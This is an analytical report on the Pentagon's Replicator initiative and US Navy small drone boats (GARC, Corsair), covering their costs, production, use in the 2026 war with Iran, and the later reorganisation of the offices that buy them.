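Replicator missed its target of thousands of systems, with the Pentagon having delivered only hundreds by August 2025. That total includes aircraft and other drones as well as boats, and the exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts told the newspaper they had never learned the precise goal.

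The best evidence for "hundreds" comes from T.S. Allen, who directed this part of Replicator at the DIU. According to the Brookings Institution transcript of the August discussion, he said his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left a couple of months earlier and had "put thousands more on contract", which were still coming off the assembly line. "I count that as a win and sort of mission accomplished", he said. Allen's figure stops in about June, so deliveries between then and the deadline would have raised it. But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* quotes similar totals from several current and former officials after the deadline. The Congressional Research Service was still using the figure in January 2026, citing one former official.

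Allen's contracts affect what the Navy would own later, but Hicks's goal was to field systems. After the deadline, the Pentagon changed how it described Replicator. An official told DefenseScoop that the administration was ensuring the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to the armed services, but gave no numbers. Sarah Pearson, a DIU director, called Replicator a "prototype effort", which was much more modest than Hicks's description.

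There is no public count of the boats. If the GARC counted towards Replicator, the hundred or more that BlackSea had delivered by August could have been a large share of the total. Both Manson and the Journal, as summarised by DroneXL, describe the GARC as part of the programme, which strengthens the case that it was one of Replicator's undisclosed purchases. Allen thought Replicator would have its most important effect at sea. He expected that by the late 2020s the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of crewless surface vessels.

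### Cost

Hicks planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two years. The number of boats that could buy depends on their price, and only estimates are public. Press reports put a GARC at roughly $250,000, about the same as a Ukrainian drone boat, while Forecast International said only that it cost less than $1 million. In a May 2024 Reuters report carried by Marine Technology News, Navy and industry sources put the price of sea drones at $1 million to $3 million.

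| Assumed price of one boat | Boats that $1 billion would buy |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | 4,000 |
| $1 million | 1,000 |
| $2 million | 500 |
| $3 million | About 333 |

The Navy may have paid more per boat than the lowest price. BlackSea had built 300 or more GARCs by spring 2026. If its $213 million contract paid for all of them and the contract's ceiling had not risen, each cost up to about $710,000, including any spares and support it covered. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 1,400 boats.

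Replicator bought other systems besides boats, but a quarter of its money would have bought 1,000 boats at the lowest price and fewer than 100 at the highest. A fleet of thousands would therefore be hard to afford if the boats cost millions each, but much easier if the Navy can settle for something like the GARC.

The Pentagon learned only after buying GARCs that they lacked the range for long missions in the Pacific, according to DroneXL. BlackSea's Timothy O'Connor told The Banner that a GARC can travel about 1,000 miles on a tank of diesel. Both statements can be true, because a boat with that range may still be unable to reach a patrol area, wait there for days and return.

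### Factories and parts

In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Preparing the U.S. Industrial Base for Large-Scale Manufacturing*, Gillham, Fuchs and Bird In Ground (2025) blame limited production on thin supply chains, a shortage of skilled workers and uncertain orders. They interviewed two unnamed manufacturers and analysed one company's parts list. Hulls posed fewer problems than batteries, circuit boards, sensors and some propulsion parts, which often came from abroad. The manufacturers had no substitutes for the most critical of these parts. One reported six-month import delays for some items, and the other said a single late shipment could stop a production line for weeks. Both found composite technicians and marine electricians harder to hire than software engineers.

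Two companies are a small sample, and the thesis does not show that a parts shortage delayed any particular Replicator boat. Kumar thought Replicator's quantities were too small to test the supply chains properly, and that the real strain would come with orders in the hundreds of thousands.

BlackSea's record suggests that the late start mattered more. By October it was building boats at three times the minimum rate in PRIME. Even at 32 a month from the start of 2025, it would have finished only about 256 by the end of August. Saronic got its production agreement three months before the deadline, for a boat it had first shown publicly the previous October. To field thousands of boats by August 2025, the Pentagon would have needed several factories at full production in 2024, when it was still choosing prototypes.

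The choice of unfinished products was partly deliberate. Kumar said the DIU had combined systems that were ready to scale with riskier, newer ones, knowing that some would not arrive in time. DroneXL, citing the Journal, reported that three of the dozen or so systems were still in development when the Pentagon selected them. Some insiders told The Washington Times that the DIU had favoured newcomers with only prototypes. Others blamed a procurement process too slow to get from contract to delivery in two years.

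### Software

Software problems limited the boats' usefulness more than the number delivered. BlackSea could deliver a GARC without a working swarm program, and a sailor could steer it with a video-game controller. But without such a program, the number of trained operators limits how many boats the Navy can use at once. The Journal reported that the Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them, according to Responsible Statecraft. Manson adds that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on a crewless boat.

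Kumar said her first thought when Hicks announced the target in 2023 was to get more hardware out, and she wished she had considered software and data earlier. Allen said it took six months to gather test and operational data from across the Pentagon before developers could use it properly. Kumar also said the technical difficulty rose sharply once about 30 vehicles had to work together, while Replicator's contracts referred to hundreds or thousands.

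### Did the Navy want the boats?

Senator Rick Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Seapower subcommittee, gave the harshest explanation in April 2026. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, he said Replicator had "forced the Navy into a one-time buy" of small USVs, and that in 2025 the Navy had planned to "zero out the entire effort". Scott did not cite a budget document, and he was arguing for more spending on crewless vessels, so his claims need independent support.

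In January 2025 the Navy's Smith told DefenseScoop that the GARC was more of a "learning opportunity" and "not a program of record", meaning that it had no established place in the Navy's long-term budget. One manufacturer told Gillham and colleagues that government demand was "episodic", which gave it little reason to invest in tooling or keep parts in stock. A former official told The Washington Times that the DIU had to buy drones itself during the change of administration because the armed services were buying fewer. Another said the Trump administration had at first treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority".

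The Saronic agreement is the main evidence against Scott, because a service that wanted to stop buying small USVs would be unlikely to sign a six-year deal with a ceiling of $392 million. But a ceiling does not oblige the Navy to spend anything, and the first large award came in July, the month Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. That law provided $1.5 billion for small USVs and $2.1 billion for medium ones, according to The Maritime Executive. The total matches the $3.6 billion for surface vessels that Scott cited at the hearing, where Gassler also confirmed the medium-USV figure. The new money may have paid for Saronic's boats, though neither the Navy nor the company has said so.

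Weak demand from the Navy therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though a less certain part than the late production contracts. Congress's $1.5 billion was 50 percent more than Hicks had planned to spend on all of Replicator, and it came about a month before the deadline. By September the Pentagon had handed the unfinished work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), with a new deadline of 2027.

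## Drone boats in the war with Iran and the Navy's plans for more, 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February 2026, six months after Replicator's deadline. By mid-July American forces had used small USVs to patrol the waters near Iran, pick up a helicopter crew and attack a naval base. Most public information about these missions comes from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East and has released only a few figures and some short videos.

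### GARC patrols in the first month

On 26 March CENTCOM spokesman Tim Hawkins confirmed that GARCs were patrolling in support of the campaign. They had spent over 450 hours under way and covered more than 2,200 nautical miles, according to the Reuters story *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026). Jeans called this the first time Washington had confirmed using such vessels in an active conflict, and found no indication that they had attacked anything.

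Those totals give an average speed of about 5 knots, an eighth of the GARC's top speed. A boat travelling at 20 knots would have covered the distance in 110 hours and drifted for the other 340. The GARCs therefore probably spent long periods moving slowly while watching an area, although a few short chases would hardly have changed the average. Hawkins similarly described their job as improving awareness of "what’s happening in regional waters".

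The totals are also small. A single boat running continuously could log 450 hours in 19 days, and the war was then nearly a month old. Hawkins did not say how many boats had shared the work, but if he was counting the hours of every GARC since the war began, on average fewer than one was at sea at a time. The patrols showed that a GARC could operate in a war zone, though they did not test the large groups that Replicator was supposed to make possible.

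A source briefed on the matter told Jeans that a GARC had become inoperable in recent weeks during a failed test in the Middle East. Hawkins declined to comment on testing setbacks, and no other source has confirmed the account or explained the cause.

### The rescue off Oman

Hawkins later said Task Force 59 began fielding Corsairs in the region in late March. The first known Corsair mission came on 9 June, when an Army Apache helicopter crashed off Oman at 3.33 a.m. local time. President Donald Trump said Iran had shot the helicopter down, although a ceasefire had been in place since 8 April.

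A Corsair found the two crew members in the water and they climbed aboard, a US official said in ABC News' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026). The boat carried them to another spot, where a helicopter hoisted them out. The rescue took about two hours. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) adds that the crew had come down in an area exposed to Iranian fire. The Corsair therefore spared the helicopter from hovering there, which is the clearest known benefit from any American drone boat in the war.

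Officials called it the first time an unmanned surface drone had rescued crew members at sea. gCaptain said only that it was believed to be the first publicly reported rescue of this kind. Neither officials nor gCaptain explained how the boat found the two men or whether someone was steering it. PRIME's requirements did not mention rescue, but a hull built to carry 1,000 pounds has room for two people.

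### The attack on Bandar Abbas

In July Trump declared the ceasefire over. On 12 July the United States hit dozens of Iranian military targets, and three Corsairs carrying explosives ran into the port at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM said they had "successfully struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility", and that the day's strikes had reduced Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping.

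CENTCOM's phrase could mean one target or two. Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) identified the target as a docked Ghadir-class midget submarine. The Maritime Executive described a pier with a gantry on rails, which appeared to be holding one of Iran's 20 midget submarines. Both outlets relied on CENTCOM's video, which ends without a damage assessment. No independent assessment has appeared, and neither outlet carried an Iranian account of the attack. The evidence supports the claim that the boats reached the pier and exploded, but not that they destroyed a submarine or put the facility out of use.

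CENTCOM did not say how the boats were guided. Its 25-second video combines footage from a drone aircraft overhead with footage from a camera on one of the Corsairs during its final approach (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*). Because the Corsair blew itself up, its footage must have been transmitted before impact, so a data link was working until late in the run. An operator could have used that link to steer the boat or only to watch it follow a programmed course. Naval News noted that the boats came in from different angles, but three operators, three pre-planned routes or collaborative software could each have produced that pattern.

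A pier is a much easier target than the manoeuvring ship PRIME had described, because planners can enter its position in advance. If planners did that here, people had chosen the target, and the boats would have counted as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, regardless of how they were steered.

Iran's defences were also weaker than those Ukraine's boats had faced. American aircraft and ships had been destroying coastal radars, air defences and drone launchers around Bandar Abbas for some time. The Maritime Executive reasonably inferred that the base had become a fairly safe place to test a new weapon, since CENTCOM chose a drone boat when it had other weapons available. The strike showed that the Corsair could carry explosives to a fixed point and detonate them, but it provided little evidence of how the boats would perform against alert gunners, helicopters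 or heavy jamming.

The Corsair also costs nearly five times as much as the Ukrainian drone boats that sank Russian warships, based on an estimate of $1.2 million per Corsair from Sacra, a market research firm cited by ABC News. At that price, the three boats cost about $3.6 million before any explosives. Without knowing the damage, no one outside the military can judge whether it was worth the cost.

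CENTCOM called the attack "the first time American forces have employed sea drones in combat operations". This seems to conflict with Hawkins's statement in March that GARCs were supporting the campaign, unless wartime patrols do not count as combat. The March patrols were the first time the Pentagon confirmed using drone boats in a conflict, and the July strike was the first attack with them that it disclosed. Other forces had attacked with drone boats years earlier, including Ukraine's and Yemen's Houthi fighters, who hit the Saudi frigate Al-Madinah with one in 2017 and killed two of its crew.

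A month after the strike, CENTCOM set up Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational unit, to use one-way attack drones in the air, on the sea and underwater, according to Stassis (2026) in *CENTCOM launches multinational attack drone task force*.

### The autumn

In early September, CENTCOM released footage of the tanker Kylo burning and sinking after an American strike in the Gulf of Oman. Some of it appeared to be filmed from sea level, within metres of the hull. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters* took this as evidence that a US Navy sea drone had been operating close to Iran's coast. The camera angle makes that plausible, but the outlet did not identify the type of boat. It also suggested that sea drones were helping the Navy clear mines and keep Iranian craft from laying more, but offered no direct evidence.

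About a week later, small Iranian boats tried to seize an American drone boat, and US forces fired on them, destroying two. Hawkins said the drone boat was a Saildrone and that all of CENTCOM's surface drones were accounted for, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026). The day before, Iranian state media had reported that two fishing boats had been attacked off Hormozgan province and that several fishermen were missing. The two reports probably describe the same event, but they differ on who was aboard the boats, and neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

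In 2022 the Navy recovered its Saildrones from Iranian ships without firing. This time American forces used lethal force to keep one, although the military has long said that the technology on a Saildrone is commercially available and not sensitive. Commanders may have had reasons other than the boat's value, such as discouraging further seizures during a war, but the episode suggests that a low price is not enough to make them willing to lose a boat.

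The week before, Iranian state television had reported the capture of an American underwater drone, a Dive-LD made by Anduril, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Hawkins said the drone had malfunctioned during a survey and was an older model that collected no sensitive data.

Iran had been using its own drone boats since the start of the war, and attacked tankers with them at least twice in the first month. On 29 November CENTCOM announced it had destroyed an unmanned boat belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, which it suspected of laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) traces Iran's work on such boats to at least 2012, when university researchers showed a prototype that could carry four kilograms.

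Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Navy, told Newsweek that these boats are cheap to buy and operate, while "dealing with the threat they pose is costly and resource-intensive". Hicks had made much the same argument for Replicator, in which China would bear the higher cost. In the Gulf, the same cost imbalance also worked against the United States, which had to protect merchant ships as well as its own.

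In September an unnamed US official told Oliverio that unmanned systems had been effective, particularly in reducing risk to American forces (*CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems*, 2026). The June rescue supports the point about risk, but the military has not published the figures needed to check the broader claim that the systems were effective, such as how many boats broke down, how often operators lost contact or how many ships the patrols detected.

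### How the wartime boats relate to Replicator

Rear Admiral Trinque testified in April that Replicator's boats were meeting some of the Navy's operational needs. By then, GARCs had been patrolling in the war and Task Force 59 had received its first Corsairs. His testimony is consistent with both deployments, but it does not show that Replicator funded any particular boat in the Gulf.

The Corsair's connection to Replicator, through PRIME, is better documented, but Replicator did not necessarily pay for the boats used in the war. According to Naval News, Saronic said it had built at least 300 Corsairs by May 2026, and the Navy had been ordering from the company since the previous summer. A Corsair that reached Bahrain in March was therefore more likely to be a production boat than one of the DIU's few prototypes.

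CENTCOM may have obtained the three boats used at Bandar Abbas through the Navy's contract or through a separate Pentagon purchase. The Maritime Executive, citing USNI, reported that CENTCOM, not the Navy, conducted the strike. According to WorkBoat, Saronic said the boats were a military variant, distinct from the version it sells commercially.

The GARC's place in Replicator remains unconfirmed. The Saildrone predates the initiative, so the September clash is not evidence of how Replicator's boats performed.

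The Pentagon has sent a modest number of vessels to the war. On 4 November it said it had delivered over 100 surface and underwater vessels to CENTCOM during the year, as part of about $782 million of drones and counter-drone equipment, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). It did not separate boats from submersibles or name the models. By then, BlackSea and Saronic had together built at least 600 GARCs and Corsairs, so even if every vessel delivered was one of these, most of the two companies' output was elsewhere. So the manufacturing capacity that Replicator lacked in 2024 was largely in place, and the number of boats in the war depended more on what commanders asked for and could operate than on production.

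### Who buys small USVs now

The DAWG's mission was broader than finishing Replicator's work. A March 2026 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee described its job as matching commanders' needs with new technology and what industry can produce. The Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for the DAWG for fiscal 2027, more than fifty times what Hicks had planned to spend on Replicator over two years. The request covers many kinds of autonomous systems besides boats.

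The DAWG soon lost its independence. On 1 July the Pentagon released a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth creating an office to manage unmanned systems across the armed services, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS). The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* lets the office direct the DAWG's missions and funding, although the DAWG's staff stay where they are. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the office also took charge of swarming software, while the DIU remained the main point of contact for companies. According to DefenseScoop, only the defense secretary and his deputy outrank the office on purchases of unmanned systems.

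Five weeks later the Navy created an office with a similar name. On 5 August, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced a single manager for robotic and autonomous systems, to combine the work of deciding what the fleet needs, developing it and buying it. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) attributes unclear accountability and slow deliveries to years of fragmented practice. The change was the Navy's second reorganisation of the field in eight months, after one in December.

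The Navy and the Pentagon each have an office with a role in buying small USVs. The Navy says its office will work with the Pentagon's, but Hegseth's memo gives the Pentagon's office precedence if they disagree. This arrangement could stop the Navy from letting its small-boat programs lapse, as Senator Scott said it had planned to do in 2025. It could also repeat a problem from Replicator, in which a central office chose the boats and the Navy had to find crews, spare parts and a use for them.

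Two other changes should make demand steadier. Small USVs now have their own budget line, so Congress can see how much the Navy wants to spend on them and raise or cut that amount directly. The Navy is also moving to recurring competitions, so companies can offer new boats in each round instead of depending on a single solicitation like PRIME. Recurring competitions also suit a technology that Ukraine was redesigning about every six months, provided the Navy buys enough boats in each round to keep production lines open.

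The Navy is also trying to work out how to use what it buys. In September it opened a centre in Virginia to develop tactics for unmanned systems, and the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said the centre would bring "operational coherence" (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*).

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a larger change: a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command that would combine buying drones with using them in operations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he put Owen West, the DIU's director, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, in charge of Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the command. West, who also runs the Pentagon's new unmanned systems office, took leave from the DIU to lead the project.

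The new command needs authorisation from Congress. In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's purchasing powers and 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it. They want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, they wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

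The memo also required the project to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. That could matter as much to the boats as the new headquarters, given the earlier shortage of trained sailors. Hicks relied on existing money and authorities, but her successors are asking for far more money, new legal powers and a permanent workforce, which would make the effort harder to abandon but slower to set up.

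### The move to medium USVs

Hegseth did not give the Pentagon office control of medium USVs (MUSVs), so the Navy still runs that programme, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*. MUSVs are large enough to carry weapons or sensors in shipping containers and can travel farther than small boats.

In May the Navy chose seven companies for sea trials, and those that passed were eligible for production contracts. In September it announced plans to order 30 ships, ten from each of three companies, according to *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026). Saronic won one of the contracts with the Marauder, a 180-foot vessel that the company says completed more than 140 test scenarios in eight days without a failure. Saronic also says the vessel can carry up to 150 metric tons and travel up to 5,400 nautical miles, according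 to *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026). Its range is more than five times the Corsair's.

The longer range addresses the main complaint about the GARC in the Pacific, but losing a ship of that size is worse than losing a speedboat. Saronic has not disclosed the value of its contract, so the number of small boats the Navy could have bought for the price of one Marauder is not yet known.
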